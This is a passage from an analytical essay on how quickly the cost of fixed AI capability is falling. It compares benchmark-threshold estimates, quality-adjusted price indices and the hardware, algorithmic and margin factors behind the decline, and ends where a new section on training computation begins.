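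The detailed data also cover a short period, beginning in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the earlier part of the five-year trend is an extrapolation, based partly on outside research. The claim that AI has become cheaper at this pace since 2021 is therefore weaker than the claim about the last three years.

Counting tokens also doesn't correct for training to the test, which could exaggerate the decline in the cost of completing tasks, as it could the decline in token prices.

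One reader, Nils Lehr, objected in the comments on the summary that AI companies may be selling at a loss, so that investors are paying for part of the price decline. This would matter if the subsidy had grown, but Anthropic went from selling at a loss in 2024 to a wide margin in the first half of 2026, which suggests that its costs fell faster than its prices. Other companies may differ, and a price war could still push prices below cost, but subsidies are unlikely to account for much of a 13x yearly decline over three years.

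Another commenter, who signs as Mira, argued that the cost of finished work includes retries, verification and a person who approves the result, and that this total should fall much more slowly than the cost of the model. A simple calculation supports this. If the model costs $5 per job and the person's check costs another $5, a hundredfold fall in the model's cost reduces the total from $10 to $5.05. Until AI can do the checking too, a 13x fall in its cost can only roughly halve the cost of such a job.

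The report's comparison with older technologies needs similar care. It found that prices fell by a yearly factor of 1.84 for DNA sequencing, 1.51 for computation, 1.16 for lithium-ion batteries and 1.05 for American household electricity, each over several decades. When Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, they are comparing the logarithms of the yearly factors (2.56 against 0.61). AI's factor of 13 is about seven times the 1.84 for DNA sequencing. The older series also track market prices of fairly uniform products, while the AI series tracks the cheapest way to pass a test and covers only three years at the start of the technology's commercial life.

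### Coding tasks and grid puzzles

Estimates from other benchmarks vary even more widely, including some that count every token. WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks on which a model writes code, receives the result and tries again, for up to five rounds. The cost of reaching a given WeirdML score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, equivalent to a 64x fall per year, far above the 13x from Epoch's study.

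The cost of matching GPT-4's June 2023 score fell by about 16x a year, much more slowly than the combined rate of 64x. Matching it cost about 60 cents a task with GPT-4 itself and about 0.14 cents in August 2025 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, a fall of roughly 430x over 26 months. The combined rate covers eleven score levels, from 5% to 55%, and measures each from the date a model first reached it. Levels with a short history probably raise the combined rate, because costs tend to fall fastest at the start.

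The choice of regression matters here, as it did for GPQA Diamond. The estimated halving time is 2.37 months (33x a year) if all the scatter is treated as noise in costs, and 1.67 months (146x a year) if it is treated as noise in dates. The two-month figure comes from a compromise between the two methods. On Aider Polyglot, a test of 225 programming exercises with only about a year of price history, the same methods give 31x and 3,200x a year. So little data can show only that the cost fell quickly.

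The cost fell most sharply on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. *The Price of Progress* reports that in December 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run an early version of o3 on it at high effort. By early 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task. The cost per task had fallen by a factor of about 5,800 in little more than a year, even though the later model scored higher.

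Published estimates of o3's cost differ, but the fall is unusually fast under any reasonable correction. At 13x a year, $3,000 would have dropped only to about $120 after 15 months. At Ord's rate of 4x a year, AI would have taken about five years to match the $3 that a person would charge, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than that within about 15 months.

Still, the case is a poor basis for a general rate. OpenAI chose to spend the $3,000 on a record attempt with a model that customers could not yet buy, so the figure was not the lowest price at which an available model could reach the score. ARC-AGI-1 then became one of the best-known tests in the field, which gave developers a strong reason to improve at that kind of puzzle. The case supports a narrower but still important conclusion, that a very high cost at the first demonstration is weak evidence of the cost a year later.

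### When a score gets cheaper and an answer doesn't

On an electrical engineering benchmark, the cost of reaching a given score changed very differently from the cost of an answer. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tested 73 models on 50 questions about analog circuits from two articles by the circuit designer Behzad Razavi. Each model answered every question three times at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Luna graded the answers. The costs below are for all of a model's 150 answers, and the yearly factors are calculated from the dates.

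| Score | Cheapest model when first reached | Cheapest in November 2026 | Fall | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2.41 (Dec 2025) | $0.22 | 11x | 14x |
| 70% | $2.41 (Dec 2025) | $0.93 | 2.6x | 2.8x |
| 80% | $19.27 (Feb 2026) | $2.73 | 7.1x | 14x |
| 90% | $79.33 (Jun 2026) | $4.77 | 17x | about 850x |

Two of the four rates agree closely with Epoch's 13x. The other two show that the threshold method is still sensitive to the chosen score even after counting tokens. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the first model to reach both 60% and 70%, so those rows start from the same price on the same date, but the yearly factor is 14x at 60% and 2.8x at 70%. The 850x at 90%, like the 900x in Epoch's 2025 study, extrapolates a few months of rapid decline to a full year.

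The 17x is also open to doubt because the cheaper models may have trained on the full reference answers, which became public on 30 June 2026. Zhang and colleagues point out that nearly 90% of the improvement in the top score came before then, so it can't have come from training on the answers. The same argument doesn't apply to the cost reductions. Every model in the table's November column was released in July or later, and the one that reached 90% for $4.77 was released in November. Some of these developers may well have finished training before June, but there is more reason to suspect a cheap model released several months after the answers became public than an expensive one released before.

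Zhang and colleagues compared the cost of answers to questions that both older models (from before 2026) and recent ones (from July 2026 onwards) had answered with full credit. The median cost of such an answer fell only from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents, but the cost for each individual question rose because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

These findings are consistent once question difficulty is considered. A score of 90% requires correct answers to hard questions. In June only an expensive model could give them, but by November a much cheaper one could, so the cost of reaching that score fell sharply. On questions that older models could already answer, newer models had little room to improve but still wrote more. The comparison of correct answers also includes every model that gave them, while the comparison of scores includes only the cheapest model to reach the score. Across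 the wider market, Zhu similarly found that buyers' cost per completed task stopped falling as reasoning models used more tokens.

The effort setting probably explains much of the rise in cost on the same question. GPT-5.2 achieved its saving on FrontierMath at low effort, while every model in *Razavi-Bench* ran at its maximum effort, even on questions that were easy for it. Buyers can get most of the savings that Denain describes by matching the model and effort to the task. If they send everything to the newest model at full effort, they may pay more each year for answers that earlier models already got right.

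## Quality-adjusted price indices

Costs can fall furthest for a buyer who always chooses the cheapest adequate model at the right effort setting, but a statistical agency also has to cover the many buyers who don't. Suppose spending on AI doubles in a year. The agency divides spending by a price index to work out how much more AI the economy is getting. If the index falls 7%, the real quantity has grown by a factor of about 2.15, and if it falls 40%, by about 3.3. Zhu finds price falls of roughly these two sizes for the same market, depending on whether the index accounts for improvements in the models.

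To build a quality-adjusted price index, an agency needs to know what models cost at every level of quality, from weak to excellent, and how far the price at each level falls from one month to the next. The lowest price of a model that reaches one required score isn't enough.

Statistical agencies already adjust the prices of some products for quality. American consumer prices for computers fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018, but Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that people did not necessarily spend that much less on a computer. The figure is for a machine with the characteristics of a standard 2005 computer, which few people wanted in 2018. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper on AI in the national accounts, concludes that no existing official index captures the fall in the price of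 AI.

### Why following the same models misses the fall

The simplest way to hold quality constant is to compare each product's price with its own earlier price. A matched-model index averages the price changes of models on sale in two successive months, then chains the averages over time. According to Zhu, statistical agencies use this method for software by default.

A hypothetical market with three models that do equally well on every test illustrates its weakness. Model A costs $10 per million tokens in January. Model B arrives in July at $5, and Model C arrives the following January at $2.50. The sellers of the older models cut their prices by only about 2% every six months, perhaps because their existing customers don't want to rebuild working software.

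| | January | July | Next January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $10.00 | $9.80 | $9.60 |
| Model B | | $5.00 | $4.90 |
| Model C | | | $2.50 |
| Matched-model index | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Average price (geometric) | $10.00 | $7.00 | $4.90 |
| Lowest price | $10.00 | $5.00 | $2.50 |

The matched-model index falls 4% in a year. Model B has no earlier price to compare with when it arrives, so the index includes it only from its second price onwards and leaves out the drop from Model A's $9.80 to Model B's $5. The same happens with Model C. A customer who stays with Model A saves 4%. One who picks a model at random typically saves about half, because the average price of this capability has halved, and one who always switches to the cheapest model saves 75%.

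A matched-model index soon consists largely of products that newer ones have overtaken, because new models arrive quickly. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, counts 22 active text models in January 2024 and 453 in April 2026. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reports that each month, better and cheaper models replaced about 30% of those offering the best trade-off between price and performance.

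The example was easy because all three models were equally good. In practice, new models usually differ in quality from the models they compete with, so the agency has to decide how much of a price difference is due to quality. A hedonic index estimates that share with a regression.

### A capability scale and a regression on prices

Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford built such an index in *The Price of Intelligence*. The November 2026 version revises several of the first version's results, including the main one. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, covering February 2024 to August 2026. Most of the price history comes from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website, whose code contains prices that the pages don't display.

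No single benchmark covers all these models, and old benchmarks stop being informative once most models do well on them. Zhu therefore combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, covering 782 models, into one capability scale:

logit(score) = discrimination × (capability − difficulty) + error.

Each benchmark has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu set GPQA Diamond's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1 to fix the units. A model with a capability of 0 should then score about 50% on GPQA Diamond, and one with a capability of 1.39 should score about 80%.

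Models from 2024 and 2026 were mostly tested on different benchmarks, so Zhu connects them through ten "anchor" benchmarks. Each anchor has enough scores from both before and after July 2024 and still distinguishes between recent models. Zhu fitted the anchors first, held their difficulty and discrimination fixed, and then placed everything else on the resulting scale. Any fault in the anchors therefore affects the whole index.

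The price regression has a similar form to the one that Gundlach and colleagues ran on benchmark costs:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect + error.

Price is the posted price per million tokens, with input given three times the weight of output. β measures how much more a better model costs in the same month. The index consists of the month effects, which measure how much the price of a given capability differs between months.

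A single β for the whole period would be a mistake, because the premium for capability shrank. A model one standard deviation more capable cost about 3.5 times as much in the earliest data and about 1.9 times as much in the latest. Zhu therefore runs the regression on 13 months at a time, keeps only the price change between the last two months, moves the window forward by one month, and chains the changes together. The prices begin in February 2024, but the first window ends in February 2025, so the index starts in January 2025.

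### A fall of about 1.7x a year

From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index fell at a log rate of 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or by a factor of about 1.7 a year (1.1 to 2.4). Over the same months, the matched-model index fell at a log rate of 0.07 a year, or about 7% a year.

Zhu also separates the change in the index into a price term and a capability term, and finds that the whole decline comes from capability. His other figures imply that the average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. The index still fell because the average model's capability improved by much more.

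The finding that the hedonic index falls faster than the matched-model index is fairly secure. It holds in thirteen of the fifteen specifications Zhu registered before running the analysis, and the two exceptions use 25-month windows, which leave only the first seven months of 2026 to measure. The size of the result is much less secure, because the estimated rate ranges from 0.34 to 0.89, or 1.4x to 2.4x a year, depending on how the analysis treats errors in the capability scale and whether it includes some of the anchors. Each estimate also has a wide interval.

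A yearly rate also gives a misleading impression of steady progress. Two of the eighteen monthly changes account for half of the total fall. Starting one month later, in February 2025, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43, so the first month contributed about a fifth of the fall. André and colleagues note that DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January that year and offered access at a tenth of the price of leading rivals. The release may explain the first month's fall, but the matching dates are only weak evidence of that.

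The index fell by a factor of about 2.4 a year during 2025, then stopped falling. The changes from December 2025 to July 2026 add up to a rise of about 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. A forecast that extrapolated the 2025 trend would already have been much too low by July 2026.

It is unclear whether prices have started falling again. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, a trade-press article from about August 2026, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen token prices within six weeks. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July, at the very end of Zhu's period. But among the 203 models that Zhu priced in both July and August, the median change was zero, and 72% kept the same price. A few prominent cuts can greatly lower the cheapest available price while barely changing the market average.

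August also led to the paper's largest revision. The first version included that month and reported a rate of 0.73. However, August was the only month for which Zhu took prices from live pages instead of archived ones, and the index's apparent drop that month turned out to come from the change of source. He removed August after seeing the result, which would normally be suspicious, but the removal weakens his headline result, and the unchanged prices of the 203 models support it.

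### The contamination audit

The index depends on benchmark scores, and developers may have trained their models on the benchmark questions. Zhu tested for this by checking whether models of equal capability score differently on a benchmark depending on when they were released. For example, if later models score higher on MMLU than their results on other benchmarks predict, they may have been trained on its questions.

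A sharper test would compare models released before a benchmark's publication with those released after it, since only the later ones could have trained on it. For seven of the ten anchors this is impossible, because nearly every model in the data came out after the benchmark did. Zhu had to fall back on comparing calendar years, with an allowance for the way scores bunch together near 100%. Nine anchors had enough data, and six of them showed a difference:

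- MMLU
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems
- HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense
- ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles
- GPQA Diamond

Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could differences in how developers trained models from different years. A generation that is unusually good at science questions would produce the same pattern on GPQA Diamond. But the six make up most of the connection between the older and newer models, so the result without them matters.

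The ranking of models hardly changes. Across 496 models, the order with all ten anchors and the order without the flagged six have a correlation of 0.998, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The measured price fall changes much more:

| Treatment of capability | All ten anchors | Without the flagged six |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |
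| Twenty random draws per model | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |

These are log rates of decline with 95% intervals. In the first row, removing the six benchmarks cuts the yearly factor from 2.4x to 1.5x.

The same ranking can give such different rates because the regression uses the distances between models as well as their order. If two models sell for $1 and $4 and are one unit apart on the capability scale, each unit of capability multiplies the price by 4. If they are two units apart, each unit multiplies it by 2. If next year's models are one unit better at the same prices, the price of a given capability has fallen 4x on the first scale and 2x on the second, even though both scales rank the models in the same order.

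Nearly the same thing happened in the real data. With the best estimates of capability, removing the flagged benchmarks halved the typical value of β, from 1.00 to 0.48, but left the average improvement in the models on sale almost unchanged, at about one and a half standard deviations. Zhu concludes that stable rankings, the usual defence of benchmark results, aren't enough to make a price index reliable. The same concern applies to the regression in *The Price of Progress*, which also uses distances between scores. The threshold method doesn't use those distances, so it is safer in this respect.

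The second row of the table makes the finding less certain. Zhu's planned method treats each model's capability as uncertain. It draws twenty plausible values for each model, repeats the calculation with each set, and combines the results. The draws add scatter to the capability measure, which flattens the fitted line between capability and price, so the calculation gives less weight to improvements in quality. Under that method, removing the flagged benchmarks slows the rate by only 0.17, with an interval of −0.32 to 0.67 that includes zero. An alternative correction for measurement error gives a slowdown of 0.40, with an interval that excludes zero. Removing the benchmarks may well halve the measured fall, but this depends on the choice of statistical method, which the data can't settle.

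The rest of the audit gave mixed results. The scale agrees well with Epoch AI's own capability index (a correlation of 0.93) and moderately with human preferences on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena (0.70), though Zhu points out that almost any competent measure would pass these checks. The data are too sparse to show whether one number can describe capability or whether knowledge and reasoning need separate scales. The scale is most accurate for the best models, because developers and testers run them on more benchmarks. Zhu had expected it to be least accurate for them. It is less accurate for the many older models that have rarely been tested.

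### The price of completed tasks

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, multiplying each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The first version of the paper reported that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The November version withdraws that result.

The revised data do not establish whether costs rose or fell. Zhu calculated three versions of the per-task index, and their central estimates range from costs more than doubling each year to costs falling by a factor of 1.6 each year. The interval around each estimate includes the possibility of no change.

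The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months, and two thirds of the per-task data use a token count taken later than the price. If a model's token use per task changed over its lifetime, the index would not reflect it. Monthly counts would fix this for future data, but nobody can collect the missing counts now.

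That leaves the question open for the market as a whole. The OECD brief warns that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more tokens per task and could raise the effective cost of using AI even as token prices fall. This is plausible, but the brief doesn't measure it, and some of the extra tokens may reflect larger tasks.

### The OECD's index and the effect of usage

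André and colleagues at the OECD published a quality-adjusted index before Zhu did. It fell by about 80% from March 2023 to January 2025, or about 2.4x a year. The newer OECD brief reports a fall of nearly 80% from January 2024 to April 2026, or about 2x a year. Like Zhu's, the OECD index uses token prices. It measures quality with a weighted combination of benchmark results, as the OECD's *AIKoD data* describes.

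Both OECD rates fall within Zhu's range of 1.4x to 2.4x. However, a single regression on Zhu's data for February 2024 to July 2026, almost the same period as the newer OECD figure, gives only 1.3x a year, with an upper limit of about 1.9x. Different quality scales may explain the gap, since Zhu's own result changes a lot when he uses a different scale.

Zhu's main index gives every model the same weight, regardless of how much it is used. Statistical agencies normally weight each product by what people spend on it, but the public data on AI don't include spending. Zhu could make only a limited check, weighting 56 models by their share of tokens in 2025. This raised the log rate for that group from 1.94 to 3.07, or from about 7x to about 22x a year.

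This result is far above the index's main estimate of 1.7x. The weights account for a factor of about three, probably because customers move towards models that offer better value. But even without weights, the quality-adjusted price of the 56 models falls 7x a year, so this group is very different from the full sample. The calculation also covers only one year and uses a single regression instead of the rolling window. These differences make the result poor evidence for any particular market-wide rate, though it strongly suggests that weighting could matter a lot.

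### Reconciling 1.7x with 13x

Roodman and Emberson's estimate for Epoch AI was that the cost of reaching a fixed score falls 13x a year. After two years at that rate, $1,000 of work would cost about $6. At 1.7x a year it would cost about $360. Here are the main rates side by side:

| What the estimate follows | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| The same models over time (Zhu) | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 1.07x |
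| All models, adjusted for capability (Zhu) | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 1.7x |
| OECD index, first reading (André and colleagues) | Mar 2023 to Jan 2025 | 2.4x |
| OECD index, newer reading (OECD) | Jan 2024 to Apr 2026 | 2.0x |
| 56 models, equal weights (Zhu) | 2025 | 7x |
| 56 models, weighted by usage (Zhu) | 2025 | 22x |
| Cheapest way to reach a score (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2026 | 13x |

Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from their definitions. Epoch's estimate tracks the price of the cheapest option, and Zhu's tracks the average price. In the invented market above, with three equally capable models, that difference alone turned a 2x fall in price into a 4x fall.

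*The Price of Progress* reports rates both for models on the cost frontier and for all models, which gives some idea of how much it matters in real data whether an index tracks the average model or the cheapest. On GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME, the difference between the two rates, measured in logs, is between a sixth and a quarter of the gap between 1.7x and 13x. The true contribution may be larger, because Epoch also searched across effort settings and token budgets for the cheapest route to each score. On this evidence, tracking the average instead of the cheapest explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

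The contribution of tokens and tasks to the gap is conjecture, and even its direction is uncertain. A general rise in tokens per task would make the gap harder to explain, but it would be easier to explain if the cheapest route to a score now uses fewer tokens, as in Denain's FrontierMath example. Zhu's per-task data can't show which of these applies. None of the three intervals reaches a 13x fall. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch's estimate, because the data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier between April 2025 and July 2026 and so omit most of the models that produced the estimate.

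The available evidence gives little support to the idea that Epoch found a faster decline because its period starts in 2023 and Zhu's index starts in 2025. When Zhu starts in 2024, he estimates a slower decline, of about 1.3x to 1.4x a year, although those calculations use different windows from his main one. The OECD's index, which goes back to 2023, fell only slightly faster in its earlier period. End dates may matter more for the most striking examples, since Luna's price cut came just as Zhu's period ended.

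Two other explanations are plausible but untested. Epoch found that costs fall fastest while a capability is new, so an estimate that weights new capabilities heavily will show a faster decline than one that averages over hundreds of mostly older or weaker models. The direction of the regression may also matter. Zhu predicts price from capability, and in Gundlach's data that approach gave rates about a third as high as predicting capability from price. Nobody has published the reverse calculation for Zhu's data.

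A forecaster can't treat 1.7x as a correction to 13x, or average the two. The 13x figure describes what a buyer could have saved by switching every time a cheaper way to reach the same score appeared. The 1.7x figure doesn't show what a typical buyer saved, because Zhu's index counts models on price lists. The one calculation that took usage into account pointed to a much faster fall. Actual savings depend on how quickly customers move to better-value models, and the public data cover that for only 56 models in a single year.

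## Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

The price of a fixed capability can keep falling only while sellers keep finding cheaper ways to supply it. Developers can repeat some of those improvements for years, but others work only once, so forecasting the price requires knowing why it has fallen as well as how fast.

The cost of producing a token depends mainly on a model's active parameters, the numbers learned in training that the model uses for that token. As Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explain in their LessWrong post, both the arithmetic and the traffic between processor and memory grow in proportion to them. The price of a task is therefore roughly

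price per task = tokens × active parameters × cost per parameter × markup.

The price of a task is the cost of using one parameter for one token, multiplied by the number of active parameters, the number of tokens, and the provider's markup (price divided by cost). Better chips and serving software lower the cost per parameter per token. Better training and model design reduce the active parameters, shorter reasoning reduces the tokens, and competition reduces the markup. Halving all four factors in a year would cut the price 16-fold.

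### Cheaper computation

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, computation that costs $1,000 would cost about $450 two years later. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips took over most new spending. NVIDIA's GB300, first sold in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, so the gain over that longer period also averages about 49% a year.

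These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, and inference often runs well below them. In the first stage of inference, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic speed is the main limit, according to Schreiber, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha. In the second stage, decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time and has to load data from memory for each token, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the processor.

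Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that bandwidth doubled about every 4.1 years, compared with 2.3 years for arithmetic performance. This difference may help explain why Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found input prices falling almost twice as fast as output prices. If so, reasoning models, which produce a lot of output, would have gained less from new chips than the headline figures suggest.

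More recent hardware seems to be better suited to inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year by this measure, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x. Both figures include purchases of additional chips, so neither shows how far costs fell. Their ratio suggests that each unit of computing power became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. If a dollar also bought 1.49 times as much computing power, it bought about 2.6 times as much agent capacity, though this estimate combines measures from different periods.

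NVIDIA claims up to 10x lower cost per million tokens on a GB300 system than on its older H200. Epoch's figures, which are based on hardware specifications, put the GB300 at only about 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the H100 and H200. Memory and faster links between chips could account for much of the gap, since NVIDIA's test replays long coding sessions. But the 10x figure is a best case reported by the company selling the newer system.

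New chip generations can probably keep lowering costs, although not every year will bring a drop as large as the switch to Blackwell did. Costs could also fall if NVIDIA's margin shrank. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, partly because Google pays close to production cost. Competition could bring other buyers closer to that price, but this would be a one-time saving.

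### Smaller models and mixture-of-experts designs

Developers can get the same quality from fewer parameters by training a small model on much more text than would minimise training cost. This "overtraining" costs more upfront but saves money each time the model is used. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers. The small model can also learn from the probabilities the large one gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the answers alone.

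Chaojun Xiao and colleagues estimated the combined effect of such improvements in *Densing law of LLMs* (November 2025). They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A density of 2 means the model does as well as a reference model twice its size. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months, or 11x a year. If running costs depended only on parameters, they would have fallen at the same rate. But density doesn't account for longer answers, and it depends on benchmarks that developers can train towards.

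That rate can't last long. If it continued, matching a 100-billion-parameter model would take less than 1 billion parameters after two years and about 7 million after four. At two bytes each, 7 million parameters take up about 15 megabytes, far too little to store the knowledge in a large model. Small models can look up some facts instead of storing them, so the minimum size probably depends on the task. Nobody knows how small a model can be and still reason well.

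Distillation has a different limit, because the small model needs a good large model to learn from. It makes catching up cheap but cannot by itself keep advancing the frontier. It can keep lowering costs as long as someone pays to train better large models. Its savings may also be smaller in practice than on benchmarks because, as Denain acknowledged, distilled models tend to be more brittle. A buyer with unusual work may have to keep paying for a larger model even after a small one has matched its benchmark score.

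Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the number of active parameters without shrinking the whole model. A component called a router chooses a few of the model's many blocks, called experts, to process each token. A model with 400 billion parameters that activates 20 billion does about as much arithmetic per token as a conventional "dense" model with 20 billion. But the provider still needs enough memory for all 400 billion, and tokens from different users activate different experts, so the cost falls by less than the 20-fold reduction in arithmetic.

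*The Price of Progress* compared dense and mixture-of-experts models on GPQA Diamond, using only open-weight models. Dense models were the most cost-efficient at the lowest prices but stopped improving at about 60% correct. Mixture-of-experts models made up much of the frontier at moderate and high cost. The paper suggests that each expert has to reach a certain size to be useful, which would limit how finely developers can divide a model. It does not present the comparison as an estimate of how much the mixture-of-experts design saves, because those models are often newer and may have had better data and training.

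### Serving more users with the same chip

A provider can also lower its costs without changing the model. The largest savings come from batching, or answering many users at once. Suppose a model's parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the hardware can read 5,000 gigabytes a second from memory. The hardware can read the whole model 50 times a second, and each token takes one reading, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second. If 64 users share each reading, the same hardware can produce up to 3,200 tokens a second at little extra cost. The gain shrinks once arithmetic or the users' stored conversations become the bottleneck.

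Early systems often used static batching, in which new requests had to wait until the longest answer in the previous group was complete. Continuous batching replaces each finished request with a new one immediately. IntuitionLabs cites a 36.9x increase in throughput at the same delay, reported in the paper that introduced the technique, and a 23x increase measured by the software company Anyscale. Both gains are far larger than a year's improvement in chips, but a provider can make this switch only once.

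Speculative decoding uses a small model to predict the next few tokens and the large model to check them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, it reads its parameters a third as often. The checking rule can keep the output statistically the same as the large model's own. The gain tends to be smaller for a provider that already serves large batches, because the extra checking uses compute that could serve other users.

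Long conversations also add to the cost of running a model because they take up memory. The model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. If a server has 80 gigabytes left for caches and each conversation needs 10, it can hold eight conversations. Compressing the caches fourfold raises that to 32. Developers compress them by storing the numbers less precisely or by designing models in which several components share the same stored results.

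Caches matter especially for agents. In Artificial Analysis's agent benchmark, sessions grow past 100,000 tokens, and the server reuses its cache of the earlier text instead of processing that text again at every step. SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip industry, notes that such sessions strain the fast memory attached to AI chips, so providers have to move some caches to slower memory or to disk.

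*InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) contrasts yearly jumps in hardware performance with continuous improvements in software. For a fixed model and chip, software improvements are limited. If a server does useful arithmetic at 20% of its peak speed, even perfect scheduling can make it only five times as productive. After that, further savings have to come from better hardware or models that need less computation. But new kinds of work can create new inefficiencies for software to remove, as long agent sessions have done.

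### Shorter reasoning and thinner margins

The evidence on shorter reasoning is mixed. Denain's FrontierMath example shows a large saving in tokens, but it combines a better model with a lower effort setting. When Zhang and colleagues ran all models at maximum effort, the newer ones wrote longer answers. There is no reliable estimate of how much shorter reasoning lowers costs each year. Developers can train models to stop once further work is unlikely to help. The potential savings are large for a task that needs thousands of tokens of working and very small for a question that already gets a 100-token answer.

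The possible saving from margins is easier to bound. Anthropic's serving costs were about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so it could cut its average price by a factor of about 6.7 if it gave up its entire margin over those costs. That would account for about nine months of price decline at the 13x yearly rate that Roodman and Emberson estimated. Further price cuts would then require lower serving costs, and the company would have no revenue left to pay for research or training.

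Anthropic's margin had widened greatly over the previous year, so competition does not explain its recent prices. Some of its products may still have become less profitable, and other companies' margins may not have widened.

### How much of the decline comes from algorithms

*The Price of Progress* tries to separate these causes. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of serving it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use the price trend for open-weight models to measure technical change, and attribute the faster fall in closed-model prices to shrinking profit margins. They divide the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware and call the remainder algorithmic progress, which includes better training data, distillation, model design and serving software.

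The table shows the results of applying this method to their data for models on the cost frontier. The margin row shows the trend for all models divided by the open-weight trend, because the published tables don't include a separate rate for closed models.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Open-weight models | 4.6x | 4.7x |
| Attributed to margins | 1.15x | 2.5x |
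| Attributed to hardware | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| Left for algorithms | 3.2x (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3x (1.4 to 7.9) |

The hardware factor appears to contain a small mistake. According to the paper's appendix, the cost of a given level of hardware performance falls 30% a year, which gives a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. But the appendix cites Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, and a 30% improvement in performance per dollar is a factor of 1.3, equivalent to a 23% fall in cost. Dividing by 1.3 instead of 1.43 raises the factor attributed to algorithms to 3.5x on GPQA Diamond and 3.6x on the mock AIME. This 10% correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, whose intervals span more than a factor of four.

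The choice of hardware data matters more. Rahman's series tracks leading chips at their release prices, and Epoch AI includes the surrounding server in those prices. Epoch's newer figure of 49% a year is instead based on the chips that companies bought. Using 1.49 as the hardware factor leaves about 3.1x for algorithms. Chips bought in 2025 were 91% better value than those bought in 2024, and using that factor would leave only 2.4x. That adjustment is probably too large, because providers also kept using their older chips.

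The margin estimates are harder to accept. A provider charges the same price per token whether a model is answering science questions or mathematics problems, so a fall in margins should have a similar effect on both benchmarks. The estimates could differ somewhat because different models set the records on each benchmark, but 1.15x and 2.5x are very different. Much of the 2.5x probably reflects faster technical progress in mathematics by closed developers than by open ones. If so, algorithms account for more of the decline on the mock AIME than the table shows.

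Like the overall rates, this result depends on including only models that advanced the cost frontier. Among all open-weight models, the factor left for algorithms drops to 1.9x on the mock AIME and 0.85x on GPQA Diamond. A factor below 1 would mean that algorithms got worse. It is much more likely that developers built many of these models for other purposes.

Gundlach and colleagues cite as support the work of Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who measured a 3.1x improvement in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 after allowing for hardware. If that is the total for two years, it is only about 1.8x a year. Elsewhere, *The Price of Progress* compares the same energy results with a yearly factor of 1.7, so they support a slower rate than 3x a year.

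Some of the same team's earlier results point the other way. Their LessWrong post compared the prices of older and newer open models on a single date, so all of them ran on current hardware and no hardware adjustment was needed. Trends at separate quality levels averaged about 12x a year, while regressions gave 3x to 4x. But the post used prices per token, which miss the cost of longer answers. Together, the studies make better algorithms the most likely main cause of the decline at a fixed score, but "around 3x" is a rough central estimate.

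### The computation needed to train a capability

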